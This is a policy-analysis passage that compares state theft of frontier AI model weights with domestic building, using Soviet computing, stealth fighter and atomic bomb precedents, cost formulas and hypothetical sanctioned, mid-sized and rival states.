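The Ryad design was sound, but Soviet industry couldn't manufacture it well. Factories made few suitable integrated circuits before 1974, and the armed forces had first choice of the good ones. Workers did much of the wiring by hand, whereas Western factories used machines. Soviet companies couldn't make high-capacity disk drives, so most Ryads used small Bulgarian drives or imported ones.

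Many Soviet engineers later blamed the decision to copy IBM for ruining a promising native school of design. Sergei Lebedev, who had designed the BESM-6, a fast scientific computer of the late 1960s, opposed the decision. The criticism has some merit, because the choice was hard to reverse. Once ministries and factories had programs written for IBM's architecture, every later machine had to run them. The Soviet bloc also couldn't overtake IBM while it waited for each new IBM model before starting work on its own. The 1980 assessment put the bloc about seven years behind in the mid-1970s and expected the lag to grow to about fifteen years by the late 1980s, when the bloc would be using equivalents of early-1970s Western computers.

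But Soviet computing was far behind before anyone decided to copy. The CIA described the computers of the mid-1960s as short of memory and built from unreliable components. Users modified their machines so much that two computers of the same model often couldn't share programs. Before 1969, Soviet and East German engineers had tried on their own to build machines with IBM's architecture, but failed because they lacked good enough circuits, which a native design for the same purpose would also have needed.

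The lag was as bad where Soviet engineers kept their own designs. They kept developing the native Elbrus line of large computers, but the CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) projected no Soviet supercomputer before 1985, nine years after the first commercial American one. It estimated that the American lead ranged from three years in internal memory to more than ten in high-performance magnetic storage. It attributed the lag to rigid planning, excessive secrecy between institutes, production quotas that rewarded quantity over quality, and design offices that paid too little attention to what factories could make. These problems would have hampered native designs too. The Soviet Union probably lost some talented designers and tied itself to IBM's timetable by copying, but copying wasn't the main reason its industry was behind.

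Buying an entire factory didn't solve the problem either. In the mid-1970s the Soviet Union bought a Japanese plant for making plated-wire memory, a type of computer memory that resists radiation, and had it built in Yerevan. The purchase was legal and included full documentation. The plant could make 120 million bits of memory a year, but in its first 18 months it made fewer than eight million, less than 5% of capacity, because Soviet metals were poor. The Japanese company stopped making plated-wire memory the same year it handed over the plant.

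Neither failure was unusual. According to The Diplomat's *How Does Industrial Espionage Affect Economic Growth?* (2017), Soviet acquisitions often led to technical dead ends instead of sustained progress. However, the 1985 assessment predicted that further purchases of complete factories or detailed know-how would narrow particular gaps, "at least temporarily".

### Stealth fighters

*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2018) argues that copying weapons has become much harder since the early twentieth century because they have become so complex. It disputes the "advantage of backwardness", the theory that a latecomer can catch up quickly and cheaply by using what the leaders have already paid to discover.

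Andrea and Mauro Gilli compare two attempts to catch up. Before the First World War, Imperial Germany built battleships comparable to Britain's *Dreadnought*, the ship that had made earlier battleships obsolete. A century later, China struggled to match American stealth fighters even though it could use espionage on a far larger scale. A stealth fighter's shape, coatings, engines, sensors and software all affect one another, so a change to one part can spoil several others. Stolen drawings show how the parts fit together but rarely why the engineers chose one arrangement over the many others they rejected. That knowledge is spread among thousands of specialists at dozens of suppliers. In the interview *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way*, Gady (2019) summarizes their conclusion that China will not be able to steal its way to the top.

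China tried to steal aircraft designs. In 2016 Su Bin, a Chinese businessman, pleaded guilty in an American court to conspiring with hackers in China to steal data on military aircraft, including fighters. China also had a large aircraft industry and could buy Russian engines. Its first stealth fighter, the J-20, entered service in 2017, about eleven years after the American F-22, and used Russian engines at first. China has since built it in large numbers and fitted it with Chinese engines. This is more progress than the article's title might suggest, but outsiders don't know how well the J-20 performs or how much the stolen data contributed. There is no sign that theft weakened China's own aircraft design, which improved throughout the period.

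A reply to the article soon appeared, with a response from Gilli and Gilli, in Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues (2019), *Correspondence*. One difficulty with the argument is that it rests on two cases that differ in much more than complexity. Germany before 1914 was one of the most advanced industrial countries, whereas China was still catching up in metallurgy and jet engines. China's industrial base might explain the delay even if copying had become no harder. The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) adds that export controls and intellectual property law keep China from key parts of that base, and that the article barely covers the arms trade, through which countries acquire advanced technology legally. A copy can also be worth having without matching the original. Slightly worse fighters may be good enough if there are many of them and they operate close to home.

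More recent evidence from civilian industry also suggests that thieves gain less than their victims lose. Kao and Tadepalli (2026), in *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions*, compiled 164 publicly known cases of espionage against American companies. China was the beneficiary in 80% of them. After a successful theft, the victim's revenue and research spending fell by about 40% within five years. They did not fall this way after failed attempts, which makes it more likely that the thefts caused the declines. Over a decade, American exports in the affected industries also fell by 40%, but China's share of the world market did not visibly grow.

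The results for whole industries are less reliable than those for companies. Chinese exports rose even in industries where the spies had failed, so it is hard to say what would have happened without theft. A 40% fall in an industry's exports also seems too large for a handful of cases to have caused. Export figures don't show gains in China's home market or in its armed forces, where stolen technology might be most useful.

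### The Soviet atomic bomb

The Soviet Union stole a complete and tested design for an atomic bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the American weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, passed on a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945, and other spies there supplied information that helped confirm it. The first Soviet bomb, detonated on 29 August 1949, was a close copy.

Most historians think that espionage saved the Soviet Union one or two years in building an atomic bomb. David Holloway, who wrote a standard history of the Soviet program, judged that the country could have built one by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence about the American bomb. Espionage saved so little time partly because Soviet physicists were very good. Two of them had discovered in 1940 that uranium nuclei sometimes split spontaneously, and Igor Kurchatov, who led the program, had enough experts to check the stolen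 results. Because the reports could have been planted, he often had them repeat calculations and experiments without telling them that he already had an answer.

The other reason is that the Soviet Union still had to make the plutonium for the bomb. It had to find and mine uranium, build reactors to convert some of it into plutonium, and build a chemical plant to extract the plutonium. Hundreds of thousands of people worked on this, many of them prisoners. Yuli Khariton, who ran the weapons laboratory, recalled Kurchatov saying that about 100 tons of uranium oxide seized in Germany had saved a year on the first production reactor. That uranium may therefore have saved about as much time as Fuchs's report. The Americans had built a working bomb a little over three years after starting the Manhattan Project. The Soviet crash program took four years even with the stolen design, in a country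 that the war had devastated.

Before the 1949 test, Soviet scientists were also preparing a lighter, more powerful design of their own, but the program's leaders chose to copy the American bomb first because it was known to work. The Soviet design followed in 1951. Theft didn't replace domestic work here, probably because the state was willing to pay for both and regarded the copy as a first step.

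### What changes when the stolen product is a file

The thieves in all these cases had most of their trouble manufacturing what they had copied. A state that steals weights can skip that step, because every copy works as well as the original.

The nearest precedent for stolen weights is IBM's software, which was one of the main reasons the Soviet bloc chose IBM's architecture. Programs could be copied as perfectly in 1970 as weights can today, but their usefulness depended on the computers that ran them. The East German ES-1040, the closest copy of IBM's hardware, loaded an unmodified IBM operating system and ran application programs on it without problems. Users of Soviet Ryad computers usually had to modify IBM's programs first, because many needed more memory and disk space than the machines had, and some had been written for organizations that worked quite differently from Soviet ones.

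For a state with stolen weights, the hard thing to manufacture is therefore the chips. If it can buy good accelerators abroad, it avoids the problems that held back the Ryads, but only while its suppliers keep selling. If it has to make its own, it faces the same difficulties as the Soviet factories, including low yields and competition from the armed forces for the best parts. In both cases, upkeep is a problem because the state has to support the model without its developer's help. The CIA blamed poor maintenance and support for much of the inefficiency of Soviet computers.

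The East German data are a better guide to the theft of know-how than to the theft of weights. Most of what the Stasi collected was information that engineers had to turn into products, and sectors near the frontier gained most because their engineers could do that. This kind of engineering skill matters much less to a state that only wants to run a stolen model, and a country with no AI developers might gain more new capability than one that already has a good model. The East German pattern probably applies to improving the model or building a successor, because both take specialists.

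A stolen model could also crowd out domestic research more than stolen documents did. East German engineers had to study what the Stasi brought them, but a ministry can use a stolen model without understanding how it was trained. It may then see little reason to fund a national laboratory whose own model is worse. If the theft is secret, most of the country's researchers can't learn from the stolen model. The Soviet bomb program suggests that a government can prevent this crowding out by continuing to fund its own designers. Free open-weight models also weaken the case for funding a national laboratory, but its researchers can study them openly.

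The tie to IBM's architecture has only a weak parallel in AI. Changing computers meant rewriting years' worth of programs. But most software that uses a language model sends it text and gets text back, so its owner can switch models with modest adjustments. Chips and low-level software tuned to one unusual architecture would be harder to replace.

The Soviet Ryad computers are a partial precedent for the hope that a stolen model could help build its own successor. Computers were already useful for designing computers in the 1970s and 1980s, so each Ryad could in principle have contributed to the next. But the 1985 assessment found that Soviet engineers were behind in computer-aided design partly because they were behind in computers, and that this slowed their work on new machines. A language model that can write code and plan experiments can do far more of the work than a 1980s design program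 could. Even so, a thousand copies of it would not have improved the metal at the Yerevan plant, and a state that makes its own chips today depends on materials and machinery in much the same way.

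## Theft and domestic building compared for three kinds of state

Whether theft is a state's best way to get a good model depends on what the state wants to be competitive at. A state that wants a dangerous capability, meaning the ability to do a particular harmful thing when it chooses, such as breaking into a defended network, may need only one server and a few weeks. A state that wants to serve its economy must run a good model, year after year, for most of the companies and offices that want one, which takes tens or hundreds of thousands of accelerators. A state that wants to keep pace with the frontier must improve its newest models as fast as the leaders improve theirs, which takes both those chips and a research organization.

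Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, propose measures that fit the last two senses. They define AI sovereignty as the extent to which a nation independently controls its AI technologies. They measure national power in AI by the nation's total computing capacity and by the number of frontier models it can use, counted for the newest generation, the last three generations and all generations. Sovereignty is then the domestic share of each:

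sovereign share of models = domestic frontier models ÷ all frontier models available

They compare a state that steals weights to a country that buys its fighter jets, which can be strong in the air but depends on the seller for the next generation.

Clancy and Naugle leave AI security to later work, but their measures can easily be applied to a theft. If a state has one domestic model in the newest generation and steals another, its sovereign share falls from 100% to 50%, because the stolen model counts as foreign. Its computing capacity stays the same. Counting the stolen model as foreign is only partly right, because nobody can withdraw it. The state can also run a single stolen copy on every chip it owns, whereas stealing a fighter aircraft adds only one aircraft to its fleet. As with a stolen aircraft, though, the thief still can't build the next generation.

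Their model also includes limits to growth. A nation with plenty of one input, such as accelerators, grows until another runs short, such as electricity, water, data or skilled staff. Stolen weights replace the data and staff that went into one AI model. They greatly help a state with idle chips but add little capacity where chips are already busy. Their model is qualitative and untested, so it is more useful as a checklist than as a forecast.

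### Four routes to a capable model

An outside state could steal a model and do little else, train its own from scratch, build on open-weight models, or run a domestic program and steal as well.

Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, estimate the cost of the lawful routes, citing projections of $1 billion to $3 billion for training a single frontier model in late 2027. A cluster of 100,000 accelerators costs $3 billion to $5 billion and draws 130 to 180 megawatts. Matching older models quickly becomes cheaper. A model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train in 2023 could be reproduced for single-digit millions in 2026, so a determined state "can always build last year's model". Some of these figures come from consultancies, and Woodward and Rogoyski describe their own cost estimates as order-of-magnitude figures.

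They conclude that no state other than the United States and China is credibly on a path to independent frontier capability. The two countries control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier models. Other states can spend tens to hundreds of millions of dollars to gain control over running models, over their data and over the rules.

| | Theft alone | Building from scratch | Building on open-weight models | Theft added to a domestic program |
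|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost, besides the chips to run the model | The operation itself | Billions at the frontier, millions for older levels | Millions for fine-tuning, tens of millions for training on Cursor's scale | The operation plus the program |
| Time to first use | Weeks to months | Years without an experienced laboratory | Days to run, months to improve | Weeks to months |
| Durability | Better than free models for some months | As long as the spending continues | Renewed by each free release | Longer, if the program can build on the copy |
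| Control | Full use, but possible hidden behaviour and no support | Full, including training | Full use of a downloaded copy, but possible hidden behaviour | As for theft, with an independent fallback |
| Skills left behind | Running models | The most | Running, adapting and testing models | Substantial, but secrecy limits who learns from the copy |
| Price of being caught | High if the state depends on imports | None | None | High, with more to lose |

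Running a stolen model costs as much in chips and electricity as running a downloaded one, so theft doesn't help a state that already can't run free models well. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators for its open-weight Kimi K3. Woodward and Rogoyski call possession of weights "necessary but not sufficient" because running them also takes chips and electricity.

Theft therefore has to justify itself by the difference in quality:

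net gain from theft = v × A − C − p × L

Here *v* is how much more the better model is worth per month than the best free one, and *A* is the number of months it stays better. *C* is the cost of the operation, *p* the chance of discovery and *L* the loss from discovery. The formula leaves out what the state could learn by building, which makes theft look somewhat better than it is.

States that rely on open-weight models risk losing access to them. Woodward and Rogoyski report that in July 2026 the American government was said to be considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, and China could also stop its companies from publishing future ones. They advise governments to store lawfully obtained weights themselves, along with enough chips to run them, because a download site can close as easily as a paid service. Storing weights preserves access to existing models but not to future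 releases.

### The costs of discovery

No state has been punished for stealing a frontier model's weights, since no such theft is publicly known. The closest precedents are American measures against Chinese companies suspected of diverting chips or copying models.

For many states, losing lawful imports would do the most harm. Since 19 November 2026 the United States has required licences for shipments of high-end accelerators to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with exemptions for American companies and their subsidiaries, according to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*. None of the five countries was accused of stealing a model. The same rule limits what Chinese companies can rent abroad. *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї*, from the Ukrainian technology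 site GSMinfo, puts the threshold at the equivalent of 750 Nvidia H100 chips. It also cites the Financial Times as reporting that Nvidia told its partners to stop supplying servers to four countries in Southeast Asia.

Governments can impose sanctions without the proof a court would require. In the same month, the Commerce Department put Singapore-based Megaspeed on its Entity List, along with a local unit of Alibaba and five other firms. Listed companies can't buy American technology without a licence, which officials refuse by default. Eastland and Diaz reported in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe* that the department cited a "significant risk" that the firms were or would become involved in diverting chips. Alibaba denied ever having diverted any, and Megaspeed has previously denied wrongdoing. A government that suspected a theft of weights could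 act on similar grounds, so a thief could face sanctions even if nobody could prove the theft.

Punishment also depends on politics. An American interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the blacklist, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to a June report, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). A smaller state would have less leverage to keep its firms off the list.

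Besides tightening security against a second theft, a joint project might cut off hosted access for every outsider while it investigated.

Retaliation could be physical. On 1 March 2026 Iran deliberately struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates with drones, and debris from another drone damaged a third in Bahrain. Clancy and Naugle use the attack to argue that data centres become military targets once AI is an instrument of national power. The attack had nothing to do with stolen weights, but a government that wanted to stop a thief from using a copy would find the chips much easier to destroy than the files. A data centre that draws 20 megawatts would also be easier to find than a few servers in an ordinary building.

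The threat of losing access to advanced chips doesn't deter model theft by a state that already can't buy them under any circumstances.

### What each state could train

The three hypothetical states have 3,000, 30,000 and 300,000 accelerators. Each uses half of its accelerators for training, and these run at the speed assumed earlier for an H100. The largest training run in the 2025 data that Clancy and Naugle use took 5 × 10²⁶ operations.

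| Training run | 3,000 accelerators | 30,000 accelerators | 300,000 accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining with 50 billion active parameters on 30 trillion tokens | 6 months | 17 days | 2 days |
| Cursor's further training for Composer 2.5 (estimate) | 1.8 years | 2 months | 1 week |
| Largest run of 2025 | 26 years | 2.6 years | 3 months |

The times in the table are for one successful run on good chips. A laboratory that spent 90% of its training computers' time on experiments, as OpenAI is estimated to have done in 2024, would need ten times as long. The smallest state would then need almost five years for a pretraining run that looks feasible in the table.

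### A sanctioned state with a few thousand accelerators

A hypothetical state of 25 million people can't legally buy advanced chips, but it has bought 3,000 accelerators of several types through intermediaries. It has an experienced cyber service but no laboratory that has trained a large model.

For a dangerous capability, theft could almost completely replace building. Kimi K3, the free alternative, is good, but Woodward and Rogoyski describe a July 2026 test by the British and American governments' AI institutes in which it was far behind the strongest closed models. One part of the test, ExploitBench, measures how well models can exploit 41 recent vulnerabilities in the component of Google's Chrome browser that runs web programs. The worst outcome for the victim is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program.

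| Test | Kimi K3 | Strongest closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Browser vulnerabilities exploited to arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | About 20 of 41 |
| Average progress through the 32-step network attack | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Complete takeovers of that network in 10 attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |
| Chance of at least one takeover in three independent attempts | 27% | 94–97% |

The last row is calculated from the one above it, and it matters because defenders may allow an attacker only a few attempts. The institutes switched off the closed models' system-level safeguards, so the results overstate what a paying customer could do, but they are a fair guide to what a thief could do, because a thief can run the model without those safeguards. As in AISI's earlier tests, the simulated network was weakly defended. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 has since overtaken Kimi K3 among open-weight models in cyber skills,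 but the closed models have also improved.

In the formula, *v* is high for a state with a particular target in mind, and *L* is low because the state has few lawful imports to lose. Even a two-month advantage could make theft worthwhile. The state still risks retaliation, and it could also lose its intermediaries, who may decide that a customer that steals frontier models is too dangerous.

The answer differs for the other two senses of competitiveness. China used about 100,000 tokens per person per day in March 2026. At that rate, 25 million people would need 2.5 trillion tokens a day, and 3,000 accelerators of the kind Huawei supplies to DeepSeek, running a model like DeepSeek V4 Pro, could process only 23% to 36% of that. Stolen weights wouldn't relieve this shortage of computing capacity, which would be the same with a free model. The state would serve more people by running smaller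 open-weight models.

A state without the staff or chips to develop frontier models can't keep pace with the frontier by any route. If it stole a frontier model, it would have one for a while but couldn't produce the next. It could spend a few million dollars adapting free models and training people on them, which would leave it better able to use whatever it obtained later.

### A mid-sized state with a national laboratory

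This state has 50 million people, 30,000 accelerators, a competent national laboratory and legal access to foreign chips under licence. Britain is a rough example of what such a state can do lawfully, though it is an American ally and has unusually strong AI researchers. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a British program that has expanded public computing about tenfold in a year, tests foreign models and supports a consortium training an open-weight national model. The Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol draws about five megawatts, whereas a frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. British officials don't claim that their spending will bring the country level with the leaders.

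Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that states like this buy several attainable kinds of capability. The next table uses their cost figures and compares each capability with what a stolen model would contribute.

| What the state needs | Indicative cost | What a stolen model would contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and software to run models for government and critical infrastructure | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Nothing, since it needs them too |
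| Fine-tuned models for national languages and priority fields | Single-digit millions per model | A better starting point, but one the state can't publish |
| Testing and skilled staff | Tens of millions a year | Nothing, and more testing for hidden behaviour |
| A model at the frontier | $1–3 billion per training run in late 2027, plus the cluster | The finished model, for a few months |

As a rough estimate, suppose discovery has a probability of 30% and the resulting loss of chip imports would do $1 billion of damage, about what the state's 30,000 accelerators cost by Woodward and Rogoyski's figures for large clusters. The expected penalty is then $300 million. If the stolen model stays better than free models for five months, it would have to be worth at least $60 million a month more than the best free one to offset that penalty, plus enough to cover the cost of the operation.

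If half the accelerators ran DeepSeek V4 Pro at full capacity, the tokens would cost $37 million to $59 million a month at DeepSeek's price for input tokens. The improvement in quality alone would therefore have to be worth more than the market price of everything half the fleet produces. Users often get more value from a model than they pay for it, and the probability and the damage are guesses. But the state couldn't offer a secret model to 50 million people, so most of its economy wouldn't benefit.

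The case for theft is stronger when the users are a few hundred intelligence analysts or a cyber unit, because they could use the copy secretly and would value the extra quality highly. But if investigators discovered the theft, the national laboratory and every company that imports accelerators would share the punishment, even though the theft had helped only a small part of the government.

The laboratory would do better with open-weight models. If it had Cursor's skills, it could repeat training on the scale of Composer 2.5 in about two months of computing. It could also discuss the results openly, hire foreign specialists and get help from chipmakers. It would stay some months behind the frontier, but for most civilian purposes that would matter less than losing access to new chips. Worldwide AI computing power is growing about 3.3-fold a year, so a fleet that stayed the same size for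 two years would fall to roughly an eleventh of its former share.

This judgement depends on freely available models staying good. If open releases ended, *A* would rise from months to years, and a laboratory that could no longer download a strong base model would have far more reason to want a stolen one.

### A large rival with its own leading developers

A large rival already has developers close to the frontier and hundreds of thousands of accelerators. China is the only country besides the United States that currently fits this description. Its best models trail the leading American ones by about seven months on Epoch AI's index, so stolen weights would supplement its domestic program rather than replace it.

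American experts disagree about which kind of access deserves the most attention. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) held a hearing on 16 April 2026. *Ranking Member Khanna and Select Committee Democrats Question Witnesses During Hearing* (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026) records that Representative Khanna asked whether distillation was the most serious threat. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called it a major issue but added that "access to compute is up there". Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute pointed to model weights and warned that the United States couldn't protect them if China decided to steal them. Dmitri Alperovitch, head of the Silverado Policy Accelerator, attributed China's rapid progress to distillation combined with access to American computing.

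Mahmood and Chan can both be right. Mahmood was speaking about how exposed the weights are, and a single theft could give China a dangerous capability before its own developers reached it. Chan's emphasis applies to the longer competition, in which China has to keep training new models.

The House Select Committee on the CCP's own account of what China pursues is mostly about hardware. In a report published the same month, the committee found that China spent $38 billion in 2024 on products and services from leading foreign makers of chipmaking equipment. It cited reports that more than 400,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips could reach leading Chinese companies under American licences, and that ByteDance was using about 36,000 newer Nvidia chips through a data centre operator in Malaysia. TSMC made nearly three million chip components for a Chinese design firm that passed them on to Huawei. In March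 2026 American prosecutors charged three people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China.

The committee lists distillation through fraudulent accounts among the things China "must steal", but it uses that phrase for some conduct that existing law doesn't clearly forbid. None of its eight findings concerns the theft of model weights. The committee does mention a former Google engineer, whom an American jury convicted in January 2026 of stealing more than 1,000 files about the company's AI supercomputers. This pattern suggests that China's companies feel the shortage of chips more than the lack of any particular model. The pattern is weaker evidence about the government, because smuggled servers leave invoices and shipping records, while a successful theft of weights might leave no public trace.

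*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (NSA, CISA and FBI, September 2026) called distillation the core of the accused companies' strategy. Events that autumn gave some idea of what happens when distillation and chips both become harder to get. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters story in The Business Times, cited people familiar with the companies who said that better safeguards against distillation had helped to delay Z.ai's GLM-5.5. They also said that Moonshot expected the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to 12 or more if it lost all its overseas computing. These claims are anonymous, and Moonshot has denied that Kimi K3 owed its performance to distillation.

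Chan told the American broadcaster VOA (*US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models*, 2026) that he expected the safeguards to slow post-training and intermediate releases in the near term, and the limits on computing to affect the large pretraining runs behind flagship models. Stolen weights would get around the safeguards completely, because the thief could generate as much training material as its chips allowed and would not need an account that someone could close. Better defences against distillation therefore make the weights more attractive to steal, unless developers protect the weights equally well. Stolen weights would do much less to relieve the shortage of computing for pretraining.

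Moonshot's estimate allows a rough comparison between the gain from a theft and the loss from being caught. Suppose theft moves a developer forward by seven months, and discovery costs it all overseas computing for *T* months. If its releases then come half as often, it loses about *T* ÷ 2 months of progress. On average, theft pays if

7 − p × T ÷ 2 > 0

| Months without overseas computing | Months of progress lost | Chance of discovery at which theft stops paying |
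|---|---|---|
| 12 | 6 | Pays even if discovery is certain |
| 24 | 12 | 58% |
| 36 | 18 | 39% |

This overstates the benefit of theft, because the developer would have reached the same level after seven months anyway. The gain disappears by then unless its researchers use the copy to improve their next model. Moonshot is also unusually exposed to the penalty. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted by VOA, said that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more heavily on overseas Nvidia chips than other Chinese developers, some of which train on a mixture of Nvidia and domestic hardware. The penalty would be smaller for those other developers.

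The new American rule already threatens Moonshot's access to overseas computing, which is much of what the company could lose by stealing weights. The Commerce Department will consider licence applications case by case, and some existing providers must obtain permission by 17 February 2027 to continue. If officials refuse most applications, the threat of cutting off overseas computing will no longer deter theft. The United States could keep some of that leverage by granting licences and making clear that a theft would end them.

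A large rival can also retaliate. Woodward and Rogoyski mention China's dominance in raw materials such as lithium. The administration's hesitation over the Entity List also shows that it considers the wider relationship with China. China might therefore expect a theft to end in negotiations rather than the harshest available penalty.

### Where theft replaces building

| | Dangerous capability | Serving an economy | Keeping pace with the frontier |
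|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctioned state | Replaces building for some months | Adds little, because chips are short | Replaces one model but not a program |
| Mid-sized state | Replaces building, at a high risk to imports | Adds little to open-weight models | Gives the laboratory a temporary lift |
| Large rival | Adds months to its own capability | Adds some quality, but no chips | Adds months, more if research can build on the copy |

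Theft gives the state furthest behind the greatest jump in dangerous capability, provided it has operators who know how to use the model. The large rival gains the most help in keeping pace, as the East German record would suggest.

A large rival also has the best chance of making a temporary advantage last. If it stole an unreleased research model, had enough spare chips and could use the model to speed up its research, it might gain more than the seven months assumed here. The other two states would run short of chips or specialists before they could do the same.

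### What a theft would tell a joint project

Members of a joint international project who discovered a theft would want to know what the thief intended. How much they could learn depends on how likely that state was to steal in any case. In the standard formula for revising a belief,

odds after the theft = odds before × chance of theft if it has the plan ÷ chance of theft if it doesn't

Suppose a sanctioned state has a 50% chance of attempting theft if it is planning a major cyber operation, and a 5% chance if it isn't. An attempted theft then multiplies the odds that it is planning one by 10. For a large rival with a permanent espionage program, the chances might be 60% and 40%, so an attempt would multiply the odds by only 1.5. These numbers are invented, but the difference between the two kinds of state is realistic.

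A theft by a sanctioned state would therefore suggest that it wanted the model for a specific use soon, because it can do little else with a frontier model and any advantage from having one will expire. Members should warn likely targets and fix the vulnerabilities the model can find before spending much time on how the theft might help the state's AI industry. They should also ask whether the state acted for somebody else. If it has far fewer chips than it would need to use the model for any obvious purpose, a better-equipped ally may have received a copy.

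The motive for a theft by a mid-sized state would be harder to infer. The state might want a better model for its intelligence service or fear that the project will leave it behind. Members could look at what else it was doing. A state cutting its laboratory's budget would probably be using the stolen weights as a substitute, while one buying accelerators and hiring specialists might be preparing to train a successor.

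If a large rival stole a model, members would learn more about their own lead than about the rival's intentions. A state that took a serious risk to obtain a model probably believed it was well ahead of its own, perhaps further ahead than public benchmarks suggest. Members should expect the rival's next models to improve unusually quickly and assume that its spies will keep trying to steal more.

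### How membership changes the incentive

Membership would change every term in the formula for theft. A member that can already use the project's best model gains less from stealing it, so *v* falls. If caught, it would lose its share of the project's chips and research, so *L* rises. Inspections also make discovery more likely. But its staff may work close to the weights, which makes theft easier. Admitting a state without protecting the weights from that state's officials could therefore make theft more likely.

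Access alone may not reduce *v* much. Woodward and Rogoyski compare frontier AI with GPS, the American satellite navigation system. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with the United States, because Washington could deny the service in a crisis. After the suspension of Anthropic's models in June 2026, the French president warned that European governments couldn't build on models that might be switched off overnight. Members whose access the project could withdraw at any time would still have a reason to want their own copy.

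Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that dependent states negotiate published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation and remedies if access ends. Members of a joint project could write such guarantees into its rules. They could also run the model on protected hardware in their own territory, where a distant government couldn't switch it off. That would put the weights within the host member's physical reach, so the other members would need to trust the hardware, the inspectors or the host.

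Mid-sized states would probably respond best to an offer of membership in a project. They want reliable access, chips and training for their researchers, which a project can supply, and they rely on imports that they could lose. The United Arab Emirates has already accepted American export conditions and limits on cooperation with China in return for a framework for a five-gigawatt AI campus.

A sanctioned state would be harder to persuade. If it wants a model for attacks that the project forbids, membership won't provide one, and it may refuse inspections anyway. Members could still offer it hosted access for hospitals, schools and cyber defence. That would give it something to lose, but it wouldn't satisfy the part of the government most interested in theft.

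A large rival would join to gain a say in how fast frontier AI advances. It has less reason to steal if it helps set the pace and can verify that the others keep to it. But it also has enough chips and researchers to leave with a copy of the model and continue alone, and that copy would stay useful for longer if the project moved slowly. Its membership would reduce the danger only if the other members could detect a copied model or a hidden training program early enough to respond.
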